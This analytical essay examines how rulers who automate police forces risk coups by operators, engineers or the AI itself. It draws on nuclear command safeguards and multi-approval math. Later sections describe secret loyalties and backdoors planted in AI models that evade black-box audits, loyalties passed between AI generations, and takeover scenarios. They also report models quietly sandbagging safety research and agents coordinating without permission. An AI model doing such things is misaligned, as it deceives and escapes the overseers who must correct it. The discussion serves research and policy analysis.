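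Engineers are harder to keep with money than generals. An Egyptian general could not take a state-owned cement factory abroad, but an engineer's skills are valuable in many countries, and savings from a high salary make it easier to emigrate. A ruler would do better to offer housing, pensions and business licences that end when the engineer leaves or the regime changes. Russia's subsidised mortgages work this way, whether or not that is their purpose. Such benefits may keep engineers from leaving, but engineers who expect the next government to honour them will let the ruler fall, as Mubarak's generals did.

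### Watching the controllers

A ruler who puts one person in charge of all surveillance can face a coup by that person. In 1973 Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, attempted a coup that nearly succeeded despite poor organisation and little political support. The regime then created more security agencies. By the 1990s its Military Security Service alone had about 5,000 members, enough to place agents in every military unit.

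Quinlivan observes that an army threatens the ruler only if it acts, while a security service can also bring the ruler down by neglecting its work. Controllers pose both dangers, so the agency that watches them has to notice missing alerts as well as unauthorised commands.

The commenter on Roff's post thought operators would be easier to control than soldiers because they would be few, unarmed, digitally supervised and less willing to sacrifice themselves in combat. A regiment of 2,000 soldiers can defend its barracks for days, but 100 operators could not hold a control room against 30 armed guards. If some operators refused to act against a crowd, the guards could replace them with reserves within minutes, whereas no ruler could replace a rebellious regiment that quickly.

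This is a strong reason not to fear the operators, and it also makes mass defection less likely. But if the operators all work in one building, a force that would once have had to seize several barracks could capture the control room instead. Spreading them over three sites would reduce this risk but require more guards. If two agencies receive separate copies of the records as events happen, a plotter has to corrupt both, whereas giving the records to a single agency would put its chief in Kzar's position.

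Software can also help identify disloyal staff. Nagawa describes how leaders can now merge personnel records from once-separate systems and look for disloyalty on a large scale. Suppose a ruler screens 200 controllers, four of whom are disloyal, with a system that catches three-quarters of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal ones. It will flag three disloyal controllers and about ten loyal ones. A ruler can investigate 13 people individually, whereas the same error rate in an army of 100,000 would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Dismissing all 13 without an investigation would be risky, since some of the ten loyal controllers might be essential, and the remaining controllers would learn that loyalty does not protect them.

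None of this reaches the engineers as easily, because they can work outside the control room and may run the screening system themselves.

### Foreign guards and foreign technicians

A foreign guard has no relatives in the crowd and little hope of ruling the country. Byzantine emperors relied on the Varangian Guard, first recruited largely from Scandinavia and the lands of the Rus. Gunitsky notes that Gulf monarchies still hire foreigners for the same reason. In 2011, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to a company owned by Erik Prince, the founder of the security firm Blackwater, for a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts.

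Foreign technicians share these advantages. They are less likely than local engineers to sympathise with protesters or have friends among the generals. But unlike the Varangians, who depended on the emperor who paid them, a technician at a foreign cloud company answers to an employer and a government that the ruler does not control. The US export-control order of June 2026 showed how quickly such a government can cut off a service.

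Research on foreign-sponsored dictatorships gives a rough idea of how much such help matters. Casey's *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020) covers all the autocratic client regimes of the postwar period. Sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain was not associated with a regime's survival, but Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse. Casey's explanation is that Moscow made its clients adopt effective measures against coups, while Western governments gave no such help and left their clients vulnerable to military overthrow. Some of the difference may reflect which regimes each patron chose to support, since a government in trouble has more reason to seek a sponsor.

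Patrons have sometimes intervened directly. French paratroopers reversed the 1964 coup in Gabon within days. Wright describes how the United Nations, Belgium and France repeatedly saved Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) from armed rebellion. This let him keep an army too divided and badly trained to overthrow him. He ruled for more than 30 years, but his forces fled in 1997 when foreign powers let rebels cross the country.

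A company that only keeps a ruler's servers running resembles a Western sponsor in Casey's study, and there is little reason to expect it to prevent a coup. To protect the ruler as Moscow protected its clients, its technicians would have to report suspicious activity to the ruler and limit what the ruler's own officers can access. But a patron with that much access can also remove its client. In December 1979, Soviet forces killed Afghanistan's leader, Hafizullah Amin, in his palace. Soviet advisers had already persuaded Afghan units to take tanks out of service for maintenance, and the attackers included a Soviet battalion that was there to help guard him.

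Using technicians supplied by a foreign patron suits a ruler who fears mass protest and the army more than the patron. The arrangement is safest when the patron has no preferred successor, but the ruler may not be able to tell whether it has one.

### Six options for one city

In a hypothetical city of two million people, the ruler plans to replace 8,000 of the 10,000 police officers with 1,000 drones and ground robots, 100 operators and 12 engineers, each of whom can update every machine. The other 2,000 officers will continue to make arrests. The table compares what each defence would add.

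| Option | Gain | Cost | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the machines into two fleets with separate software | No engineer can seize all 1,000 machines | A second supplier and 12 more engineers, poorer coordination against crowds, and a higher risk of a coup attempt while the ruler builds the second fleet | Insider coup |
| Recruit controllers from the ruler's tribe | Controllers expect to fall with the regime | Fewer good engineers and more failures, and a relative may want to take over | Mainly refusal during an uprising |
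| Rotate engineers every two years | Less time to prepare a plot | Four more engineers, and 64 former ones after ten years | Insider coup |
| Give engineers benefits that end if they leave or the regime falls | Less reason to plot or emigrate | Money, and more influence for the engineers | Insider coup, and refusal if engineers believe the benefits would end |
| Put operators in a guarded control room and send the records to two agencies | Guards can quickly remove operators who refuse or plot | A single target for plotters, and little control over engineers | Mass defection, and coups by operators |
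| Hire foreign technicians | Few ties to the crowd or the army | A foreign government can withhold the force or help a rival | Mass defection, and coups by local engineers |

The guarded control room is a sensible place to start because it is the cheapest of these defences and reduces both dangers. However, it does almost nothing to reduce the danger from the 12 engineers. Rotation and benefits make them less likely to betray the ruler, but only the second fleet would leave the ruler with working machines if an engineer did. Locks that require several people to approve an order could reduce the danger from engineers further, if the engineers cannot bypass them.

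The second fleet helps only if it wins more than half of its fights against a rogue fleet. The 2,000 remaining officers might give it that margin by guarding its charging stations and arresting the rogue fleet's engineers. Recruiting those officers widely would also help with the problem Greitens describes, since they would know the neighbourhoods, while the cameras only record them.

The order of these steps matters as much as the choice of steps. If the ruler builds both fleets while all 10,000 officers are still employed, the first fleet's 12 engineers have little chance of overpowering everyone else. If the ruler dismisses 8,000 officers to pay for the first fleet and adds the second later, those engineers learn that they are about to lose their monopoly when only 2,000 officers remain who could stop them.

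## Can locks and split authority keep the machines loyal?

Since 1945, governments with nuclear weapons have had to entrust enormous force to a few people. They have developed coded locks, rules that require two people to act together, and ways to check that an order is genuine. A ruler could build versions of all three into an automated police force.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use and should never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem, because measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, explain that weapons are readier for use, and more likely to survive an attack, if the military disperses them, moves them around and lets local commanders decide when to fire, but they are safer from misuse if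 the government stores them in a few places and keeps the codes itself.

Police drones would have to meet the same two demands. They fail the "always" test if controllers withhold them when the ruler wants them used against a crowd, and the "never" test if a plotter turns them on the palace. A lock that makes a coup harder may therefore bring back some of the risk of refusal that the ruler automated security to avoid.

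Feaver also contrasted two ways of organising control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the ability to use the weapons to themselves, for example by holding the codes. Under delegative control, they give commanders that ability in advance. Assertive control is better at preventing unauthorised use, but the weapons may be useless if an attack kills the leaders. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) notes that some states cannot accept this risk, and may change how tightly they control their weapons as a crisis unfolds. In the institute's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), the political scientist Vipin Narang argues that the contrast is too sharp, because every state gives its commanders the ability to use the weapons at some point, and states differ mainly in when.

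During an uprising, a ruler with an automated force would want local commanders to be able to act quickly, but an uprising is also a good moment for those commanders to attempt a coup.

### Two people and a code

A two-person rule requires two people to act together at every sensitive step, so one traitor is not enough. Early American bombs suited this rule because the military stored the nuclear core separately. The technology blog computer.rip (2023) describes hardened vaults that few people could enter, with mechanical locks to enforce the rule. The W-25 warhead, introduced in 1957, was a sealed unit that the Air Force stored fully assembled, so the vault no longer protected it.

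In 1960, a congressional committee found that only a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine protected some American nuclear weapons in Europe from unauthorised use. This led to the permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that prevents it from arming until someone enters the right code. Engineers built later versions deep into the warhead and designed them to disable it after too many wrong codes.

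The armed forces were slow to adopt these locks. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, about half of the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks in the early 1980s. Until 1977, the US Strategic Air Command reportedly used launch procedures for its long-range missiles that bypassed the normal codes. Britain armed one type of bomb with a bicycle lock key until it withdrew the bomb in 1998. Officers who worry that a code might not arrive in time have a reason to get around the lock, and police commanders facing a crowd would have the same reason.

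An automated force could use cryptography for the same purpose. Each machine would store a public key and obey only orders digitally signed with the matching private key. A plotter who captured a drone and copied its public key still could not sign an order.

The ruler could also adopt multi-party authorisation, a rule that an order takes effect only if several designated people approve it. The ruler could enforce this by splitting the private key, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and any two people together should be able to recover it. The designer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right. One person receives the point (1, 10) and another the point (2, 13). A single point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height, but two points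 determine the line and therefore the key. To require three people, the designer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems do this with very large numbers, and some can sign an order without assembling the whole key in one place.

Some nuclear safeguards don't suit a police force. If drones disabled themselves after too many wrong codes, a plotter could enter wrong codes on purpose to keep the ruler from using them during an uprising.

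### The bomb in the Sahara

In April 1961, France was preparing to test its fourth nuclear device at Reggan, in the Algerian desert, when four generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers. Their leader, Maurice Challe, telephoned Jean Thiry, a fellow air force general who was in charge of the test, and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels. President Charles de Gaulle's government ordered Thiry to detonate it.

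Thiry hesitated. The commander of French forces in the Sahara had joined the rebels, and nobody knew which side the soldiers at the base would take. The colonel who ran the base kept its armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. The scientists sent out a heavily guarded decoy convoy while an engineer drove the bomb's core to the firing tower, about 50 kilometres away, in his Citroën 2CV. At 3 a.m. on 25 April, the base cut its communications with Algiers, and at 6:05 the bomb exploded. The rebel generals had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew.

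Sokolski and Tertrais find that politics influenced the timing of France's bomb test, which is usually explained as a way to keep the bomb from the rebels. The technicians had postponed the test to 1 May because they needed more time, but the government brought it forward. The explosion released roughly one kiloton, compared with the 6 to 18 that the designers expected, perhaps because of the rush. People at the site also feared that the rebels would use the device for blackmail, but Jadaliyya's *An Atomic "Adventure" in Empire* (2022) reports that there is no evidence the generals seriously intended to seize it. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) points to another motive for the test, de Gaulle's wish to make a symbolic show of authority.

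Locks played no part in this account. The test team had its own line to Paris and depended on Algiers only for supplies, so the rebels could not simply order it to hand over the bomb. Beyond that, the outcome depended on Thiry. France could use up its only device at the site without weakening its position in Algeria, whereas a ruler who destroyed a drone fleet to keep it from plotters would no longer have it to use against the next crowd.

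### Gorbachev's briefcase

During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters isolated Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday residence in Crimea. Officers in a nearby guesthouse looked after his Cheget, a briefcase terminal through which he could authorise a nuclear strike. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, reconstructs what happened to it from testimony in the prosecutors' investigation. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August, the officers' communications equipment went dead because the KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled the lines. Their superiors in Moscow were told that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The next day, the General Staff had the officers fly back to Moscow with the terminal, its memory erased.

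The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff had the other two briefcases. Tsypkin counts both men as supporters of the coup, though the Los Angeles Times (1991) said in a correction that nobody had established this about the chief of staff. But the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force doubted the coup would succeed. According to sources Tsypkin considers well informed, they agreed to stop the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow also deactivated the two remaining briefcases.

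It is still unclear what the system would have allowed. The colonel responsible for the president's terminal testified that nobody could command the nuclear forces without it, while a senior defence official said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. The Los Angeles Times cited a leading Soviet space scientist and several American experts who thought the highly centralised and automated system had been at risk. Tsypkin argues instead that the technical barriers made it practically impossible for one faction to seize control of the arsenal. He thinks the weakness was political, because the officers who kept the briefcase let the KGB cut off the president.

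Gorbachev's successors seem to have drawn a similar lesson. As far as Tsypkin could tell, they left the nuclear command system as it was but took the president's bodyguards and communications away from the main security service. The head of a president's own guard could still misuse his position. When Boris Yeltsin had a heart attack in 1995, his security chief, Alexander Korzhakov, illegally took the nuclear briefcase and reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power."

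The coup also shows that a ruler can lose control of a force without anyone else gaining control of it. That was acceptable for nuclear weapons because nobody needed to use them during the coup. But a ruler who needs police drones to defend the palace could fall even if the locks stop anyone else from using them.

### Torges's three safeguards

In an article on how automation concentrates control of an army, Torges sorts the methods of nuclear states into three types that armies could adopt for AI. The table applies these types to an automated police force.

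| Safeguard | Purpose | Example in a police force | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force acts only on genuine orders | Signed orders and well-protected networks | A genuine order from a disloyal commander |
| Containment | One compromised person or system can affect only part of the force | Separate keys and software for each district | A plot across several districts, or a flaw they share |
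| Soundness of command | Someone checks orders from the top | Several approvals, or machines that refuse illegal orders | Approvers who plot together |

Torges argues that commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control from hackers, rebels and faulty machines. Commanders often resist soundness because it limits what they can do themselves, and it usually cannot be put in place without their consent.

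American nuclear practice fits this pattern. Two-person rules apply to the crews who handle and launch the weapons, but the doctrine quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* gives authority over nuclear operations to the president alone. The main check on the president is that officers may refuse an illegal order. Insinna (2017), in *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order*, reports that General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said he would offer President Donald Trump alternatives to an illegal strike. This check is narrow because, according to Shulkitas (2026) in *The Discipline of Refusal*, military doctrine clearly requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but has no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns.

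Sources disagree about how many officials must agree to a Russian nuclear strike. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a nuclear briefcase. Sokolski and Tertrais write that, by some accounts, all three must agree, along with a commander of the strategic forces, but that most informed sources say any one of the three can launch a strike. A single plotter could use the arsenal easily under the second arrangement but only with great difficulty under the first.

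However, Torges's distinction depends on which commander has to accept the safeguard. Permissive action links strengthened the president's control, but the American military resisted them for years because they took power away from officers in the field. A ruler who orders such locks for a drone fleet may meet the same resistance from police chiefs. Containment also has a drawback for the ruler, since separate districts, like rival forces, find it harder to act together against a crowd.

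A ruler might also welcome sound controls as long as they apply only to other people. For example, the police commander might need three approvals to send armed drones into the capital, while the ruler needs none.

### How many approvals?

Suppose five controllers each hold a key, and an order takes effect when at least k of them approve it. Each has a 5 percent chance of joining a plot, independently of the others. With k = 1, a plot needs only one of them, and the chance that at least one joins is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent. Each also has a 10 percent chance of refusing an order from the ruler, which fails if fewer than k approve it.

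| Approvals needed (k) | Chance that a plot musters k | The same, with a 2% chance that all five turn together | Chance that the ruler's order is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 24.2% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 41% |

If the controllers decide independently, requiring three of the five to approve an order looks like a good compromise. Requiring three approvals instead of two makes a successful plot about 20 times less likely, and more than 99 percent of the ruler's orders still go through. Requiring all five would block 40 percent of the ruler's orders.

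But controllers may share a motive, for example if they belong to the same ethnic group or all learn that the ruler plans to replace them. The third column adds a 2 percent chance that such a motive turns all five at once. With three approvals, the risk of a plot is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1 percent, and almost all of it comes from the shared motive. Requiring two more approvals would reduce the risk only to 2.0 percent. Halving the chance of a shared motive would reduce it to 1.1 percent, so a ruler gains more by choosing five people with different loyalties than by requiring more approvals.

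Refusals can also have a shared cause, which can produce a mass defection with five people instead of thousands. If a huge, peaceful crowd created a 5 percent chance that all five controllers would refuse together, an order from the ruler that required three approvals would fail 5.8 percent of the time.

Approvers also have to be reachable. If each has a 10 percent chance of being out of contact and a 10 percent chance of refusing when reached, three approvals fail to arrive about 5 percent of the time. Plotters can raise that figure by arresting approvers or cutting their telephone lines, as the KGB cut Gorbachev's.

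Requiring more approvals also makes it easier to stop the ruler from using the force. If k of five keyholders must approve each order, plotters need k of them to turn the force against the ruler and 6 − k to block the ruler's orders. If three must approve, plotters need three people in either case. If all five must approve, one disloyal keyholder can block every order, and the chance that at least one of the five is disloyal is 22.6 percent.

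A ruler could avoid being blocked by keeping a master key that works alone, but that would make capture more dangerous. Suppose plotters have a 3 percent chance in a given year of capturing the ruler and being able to force the ruler to use the key. If the key also needs approval from any two of the five controllers, who decide independently, the chance that the captors can use the force falls to about 0.07 percent. The controllers would block the ruler's own orders only 0.05 percent of the time. Fear of capture gives a ruler a selfish reason to accept the kind of check that Torges expects commanders to resist. But nobody could use the force if the ruler died or lost contact, so the palace guards might have to fight without it.

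### Approving thousands of orders

Governments hope never to order a nuclear launch, so requiring several approvals adds little work, but police make decisions all day. If 1,000 machines each stopped 20 people a day, and three people each spent half a minute approving every stop, the approvals would take 500 hours a day. That would require more than 60 full-time staff, and the ruler would again depend on a larger group of people who could refuse.

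The ruler could require approvals only for the most dangerous orders, such as firing weapons, changing the machines' software or sending more than 50 machines to one place. A plotter might get around the last rule by sending 20 groups of 49 to different streets near the palace. To prevent this, the system would have to count all the machines in the area, not just those in each order.

Requiring several approvals also offers little protection against a controller who feeds the approvers false information. If all five read the same false report that armed rebels are approaching, they may all approve an attack on loyal troops. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that an American missile launch shown on his computer system was false, and did not alert his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, argues that requiring human approval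 does not guarantee such judgement. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not prevent AI from supplying the information people use to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before adequate safety and security frameworks exist.

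Approvers would need a separate way to check such a report, like phoning a police station near the reported attack, and that takes time.

### What locks cannot do

The people who build and maintain the locks can get around them. An engineer who writes the software that checks signatures could make it accept an extra key, or install an update that skips the check. The five approvers would not know until the machines obeyed an order the approvers had never seen. Requiring several engineers to sign each update would help if the other signers understood the update well enough to spot a hidden change.

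Sokolski and Tertrais list two nuclear cases that show the limits of locks. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had nuclear weapons on its soil but not the codes to launch them, and it ordered a study of how to bypass the codes. A lock can stop someone who has a few hours, but it is weaker against someone who has physical possession, skilled engineers and months to work. In Pakistan, the network run by the nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan copied three warhead designs and passed at least one to another country, which codes on the finished weapons could not have prevented.

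Locks also need maintenance, which people may neglect. When Lyndon Johnson became president in 1963, an official discovered that for six months nobody had updated the codes used to verify the president's orders. Around 2000, Bill Clinton lost his authentication card, and nobody noticed for several months. A similar lapse in a police force might go unnoticed until the ruler tried to use the drones against a crowd.

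An AI-run machine could also pass every check and still betray the ruler because of a secret loyalty. Forethought's researchers recommend auditing AI systems for such loyalties.

A ruler might replace the officials who approve orders with machines that have a singular loyalty, meaning they obey one person above law and institutions. Nobody could then veto the ruler's orders, but the ruler would have to trust the machines' builders completely and would lose the officials who might have stopped a forged or coerced order.

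Machines that refuse illegal orders would protect better against a coup, because a general who captured the command centre could not simply order them to arrest the president. But the same machines might also refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. In Romania in 1989, refusal spread through the army as officers watched one another, whereas machines that all ran the same software might refuse the ruler's order at once.

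## Could AI replace the operators and engineers as well?

The argument that automation replaces the danger of mass defection with that of an insider coup assumes that machines need people to run them, which may not remain true. If AI can direct the drones, repair its own software and build its own successor, a ruler will depend on operators and engineers only for a while. A ruler who survives that period will no longer have to fear either danger.

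### A ruler who needs almost nobody

Forethought's researchers argue that AI systems loyal only to the ruler could do the work of soldiers, civil servants and the wider workforce. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve little, because the ruler could replace the strikers with AI.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers had the guns, but they could not run the country without everyone else's cooperation. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could change this by replacing the people who refuse to cooperate.

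A head of state might obtain such systems openly. Davidson imagines a US president who, at a time of tension with China, insists that military AI should follow the commander-in-chief, arguing that drones have never checked whether an order was legal. The president would not need AI that gives brilliant strategic advice or is secretly loyal to him or her. The drones would clear protesters off the streets, though Davidson does not expect a massacre, and the president would ignore the courts and legislature a little more each time nobody could stop it. A dictator would find this easier because fewer institutions could object.

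AI would probably not replace all the controllers of a police force at once. Operators could be replaced early, because they mostly supervise machines and confirm their choices. Software engineers could be next, as AI learns to write, test and install updates. The people who swap batteries, replace broken cameras and keep the power on might stay longest, because AI needs capable robots to do their work. They have less power over the force than engineers do, but a ruler who needs hundreds of them still has to worry about a strike.

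Replacing more engineers with AI also does not always make the ruler safer. Suppose a force has 12 engineers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of turning traitor independently of the others, and every software change needs two signatures. The chance that at least two of them turn is about 0.6 percent. If AI replaces ten, both of the remaining engineers would have to turn, and the chance falls to 0.01 percent. But if AI replaces 11, nobody is left to give the second signature, and the risk rises to 1 percent, higher than it was with all 12. The ruler could have an AI system check the last engineer's work, but the same engineer may maintain that system.

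### How much of the controllers' work AI already does

Gunitsky and Schneier's forecast that engineers will stay necessary for the foreseeable future may not hold for long in software. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. It often finishes programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a report by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025.

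Progress in the US military is less even. Kane and Chaudhry write that AI is now central to American warfighting. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) describe an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base that was used in 2025 to build courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from. But in *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) finds little sign that AI has revolutionized office work at the Pentagon.

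Using autonomous drones as a case study, Steckler (2026) lists eight bottlenecks to the US military's adoption of AI, including cultural inertia, industrial problems, testing requirements and the difficulty of integrating new systems. An autocrat could override some of the others, such as political obstacles and outside oversight, but could not make a factory produce drones it lacks the parts for, or make new software work with old radios, just by ordering it.

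A ruler should care more about who can change the system than about who writes its code. An engineer who directs a team of AI agents still decides what they build and whether to install it. With such a team, one disloyal engineer could do work that used to take ten people, any of whom might have reported the plan. So AI may make the remaining engineers more dangerous when it does most of the engineering but not all of it.

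Gunitsky and Schneier are probably right about the next few years, at least for most autocracies, and Forethought's researchers may be right about what follows. But a ruler whose country cannot build advanced AI would have to get the engineers' AI replacements from a supplier, and would then depend on whoever built them.

### Why the builder may matter more than the operator

The builder could give the AI a secret loyalty to someone other than the ruler. Forethought's researchers compare such a system to a human spy. The AI might appear to put the law and the good of society first while it advances the interests of a small group. A spy is one person, but a whole AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems.

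A secret loyalty could also pass from one generation of AI to the next. In Forethought's example, the head of an AI company has replaced the employees with AI systems loyal only to the head, and tells them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. That generation does the same when it designs its successors. No other human needs to know. The customers, including governments, receive AI that passes their security tests and follows their orders until it betrays them.

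A ruler can dismiss an operator and cancel the operator's access the same day, but if the builder has given the machines a secret loyalty, it would remain in every machine after the builder is dismissed, and perhaps in the AI systems that check the machines. The builder could therefore have more power over the force than the person who runs it, even after years without contact.

Whether replacing the engineers is still worthwhile depends partly on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose the ruler replaces the 12 engineers, who posed a yearly risk of 0.6 percent, with an AI system that has a 5 percent chance of containing a secret loyalty its builder will use. The risk from the engineers would take a little over eight years to add up to 5 percent, so the AI is safer only if the ruler expects to stay in power longer than that.

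Recovery would also be harder without engineers. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese intelligence corrupts an American coding model so that it puts subtle flaws into the software it writes. The model's developer discovers this nine months after release. By then nobody can tell which code is safe, and businesses and government agencies have to rewrite years of work. A ruler who had dismissed the engineers would have to rely on another AI system to do the rewriting, and that system might have the same problem.

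### How well can anyone detect a secret loyalty?

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish simple backdoors, in which a particular trigger sets off harmful behaviour, from sophisticated secret loyalties, in which a model pursues someone's interests across many situations without a trigger. They considered the first kind already feasible. They thought AI models still lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for the second, but might acquire them in the near future.

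They recommend four kinds of defence: securing the computers on which developers build AI, checking the training data, testing the finished model, and monitoring it in use. Monitoring matters because the other three can never make a customer certain that a model is clean. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried some of these defences on small models they built for the purpose. Each model behaved like an ordinary assistant except in certain conversations, where it encouraged extreme acts that would help a particular politician. Auditors who could only question the model and read its answers did not find the loyalty unless they knew which politician it served, and usually missed it even then. Checking the training data worked better, although Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker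 might evade such checks.

These models were much smaller than the best systems of 2026, and their loyalty did not always appear when it was meant to, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily anyone could corrupt an advanced system. Lamerton and Roger also did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings, which may detect more than questioning does.

The results are discouraging for a ruler, however, because the more successful method needs the training data, which a government that buys or rents a finished model may never see. The company that has the data is also most able to plant the loyalty.

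The ruler at least has a list of suspects, such as the top generals, an ambitious cousin and the supplier's chief executive. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test plausible beneficiaries and triggering situations one at a time, but note that this would be expensive. With 20 suspects, 50 situations and 20 test conversations for each combination, the auditor would need 20,000 conversations and could still miss an unexpected situation. Someone would also have to judge the results, and if the ruler doesn't trust AI to do this, the ruler would still need engineers as auditors.

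### Could the machines themselves be the disloyal insiders?

AI could also betray a ruler without any human telling it to. Davidson says a president who knew that AI had goals of its own would be unwise to give it control of a robot army. A president who wrongly believed the AI was loyal might use it to stage a successful coup but later lose power to it.

In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms. An AI system that learned to manipulate the US president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and civic groups. In a dictatorship, where one person can overrule everyone else, manipulating that person might be enough to take control.

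Harari's argument also applies to human advisers, who have long manipulated isolated rulers. AI could make the problem worse if it replaced them, because human advisers contradict and inform on one another. A ruler who got all reports from one AI system would have no rival account to check them against. The system could cause harm without seeking power. If its training rewarded reports that pleased the ruler, it might learn to leave out bad news, as frightened officials do.

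*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that an autocrat cannot deter AI agents with punishment, and that the agents may be able to copy themselves or move to computers abroad. The paper also argues that patriotism and honour don't motivate them, so they can only simulate loyalty to the nation or the party.

Rulers punish disloyal people because they cannot rewrite them, but an engineer can retrain a faulty AI system, restore an earlier version or delete it. Plotters would also have trouble bribing or frightening a system that has no use for money and no fear of prison. The ruler still needs a reliable way to detect and correct disloyalty, which requires auditors who understand the system.

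There is already evidence that AI agents can do some of the things disloyal insiders do. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, much as an official might quietly work badly to withhold help. In August, the evaluation organisation METR described AI agents that had coordinated with one another without permission during a test, as plotters need to do. The agents were not trying to take political power in either case, but a ruler might lose control of a force even if its machines had no such aim.

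### Why Steckler doubts that AI could seize an army

Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) accepts that badly controlled military AI is dangerous, but doubts that AI could overthrow a government by force. To do so, AI would have to seek power, be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and get careless humans to give it the opportunity. It could then take over existing weapons, manufacture its own, or persuade armies not to fight.

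Most weapons are hard to take over remotely. The United States has more than two million troops, and their equipment is generally locked up, offline and controlled by people. Steckler once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. Steckler says AI agents could disable virtually none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and power grid. Most of today's drones have human pilots, and someone has to switch the drones on or load them onto a catapult.

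Armed forces also replace old equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler therefore expects the United States to have plenty of time to notice the danger before its military depends on AI.

Steckler thinks AI could overcome any one of the obstacles but is unlikely to overcome all of them. If each of the three conditions had an independent 30 percent chance of being met, the chance of all three would be 2.7 percent. However, the conditions may not be independent, because a government careless enough to hand its weapons to AI would also give the AI the physical means to win. If the third condition guaranteed the second, the chance would rise to 9 percent.

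Some of these obstacles would stop human plotters too, but others would not.

| Obstacle to AI | Would it stop human plotters? |
|---|---|
| AI would have to seek power | No, because plotters already do |
| Most weapons are locked up and offline | It would stop an engineer acting alone, but not officers with the keys |
| People have to launch the drones | Only if the plotters cannot win over enough crews |
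| Armies adopt new technology slowly | It delays plots by engineers, but officers can use existing weapons |
| Forces are spread over many bases | Often not, because control of the capital may be enough |

Human plotters' greatest advantage over an AI system is in persuading armies not to fight, because other commanders know them and may expect favours afterwards. An AI system would have to threaten or deceive those commanders, or work through a human they trust.

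Steckler's reasons also depend on the size and habits of the US military. In the earlier example, a ruler who replaces 8,000 of a city's 10,000 police officers with machines removes many of the people and much of the offline equipment that Steckler relies on. A rogue AI system would still face the remaining 2,000 officers and whatever army the country has, but it would start with an armed force already in the capital, as would a disloyal engineer.

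### Controllers who expect AI to replace them

A ruler could be in the most danger during the transition from human controllers to AI. Controllers who know they will soon lose their jobs and their power over the force have a reason to act while they still can. There is no known case involving AI, so this is an inference from how human guards, such as the Janissaries and General Tchiani, behaved when they faced replacement.

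Suppose an engineer earns one unit of money a year and expects to keep the job for another 20 years. Loyalty is then worth 20. A coup has a 25 percent chance of success and would pay 40 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so it is worth 10 on average, and the engineer stays loyal. If the ruler announces that AI will take over the job in two years, loyalty is worth only 2, and the coup becomes the better choice.

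The ruler could offer a pension of half the engineer's salary for the other 18 years. That would raise the value of loyalty to 11, but only if the engineer trusted the ruler to pay. An engineer who was less than about 89 percent confident of being paid would still do better by joining the coup. That much confidence would be hard to justify, because once the AI works, the ruler no longer needs the engineer and can save money by stopping the pension.

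Waiting would also weaken the engineer's position, because as AI takes over more of the work, the engineer has access to less of the force and a coup becomes less likely to succeed. An engineer who intends to act therefore has reason to do so soon after learning of the plan to replace them. A ruler might try to keep the plan secret, but the current engineers would probably have to connect the new AI to the machines and explain how everything works. A foreign supplier could do some of this instead, if the ruler were willing to give it the engineers' access.

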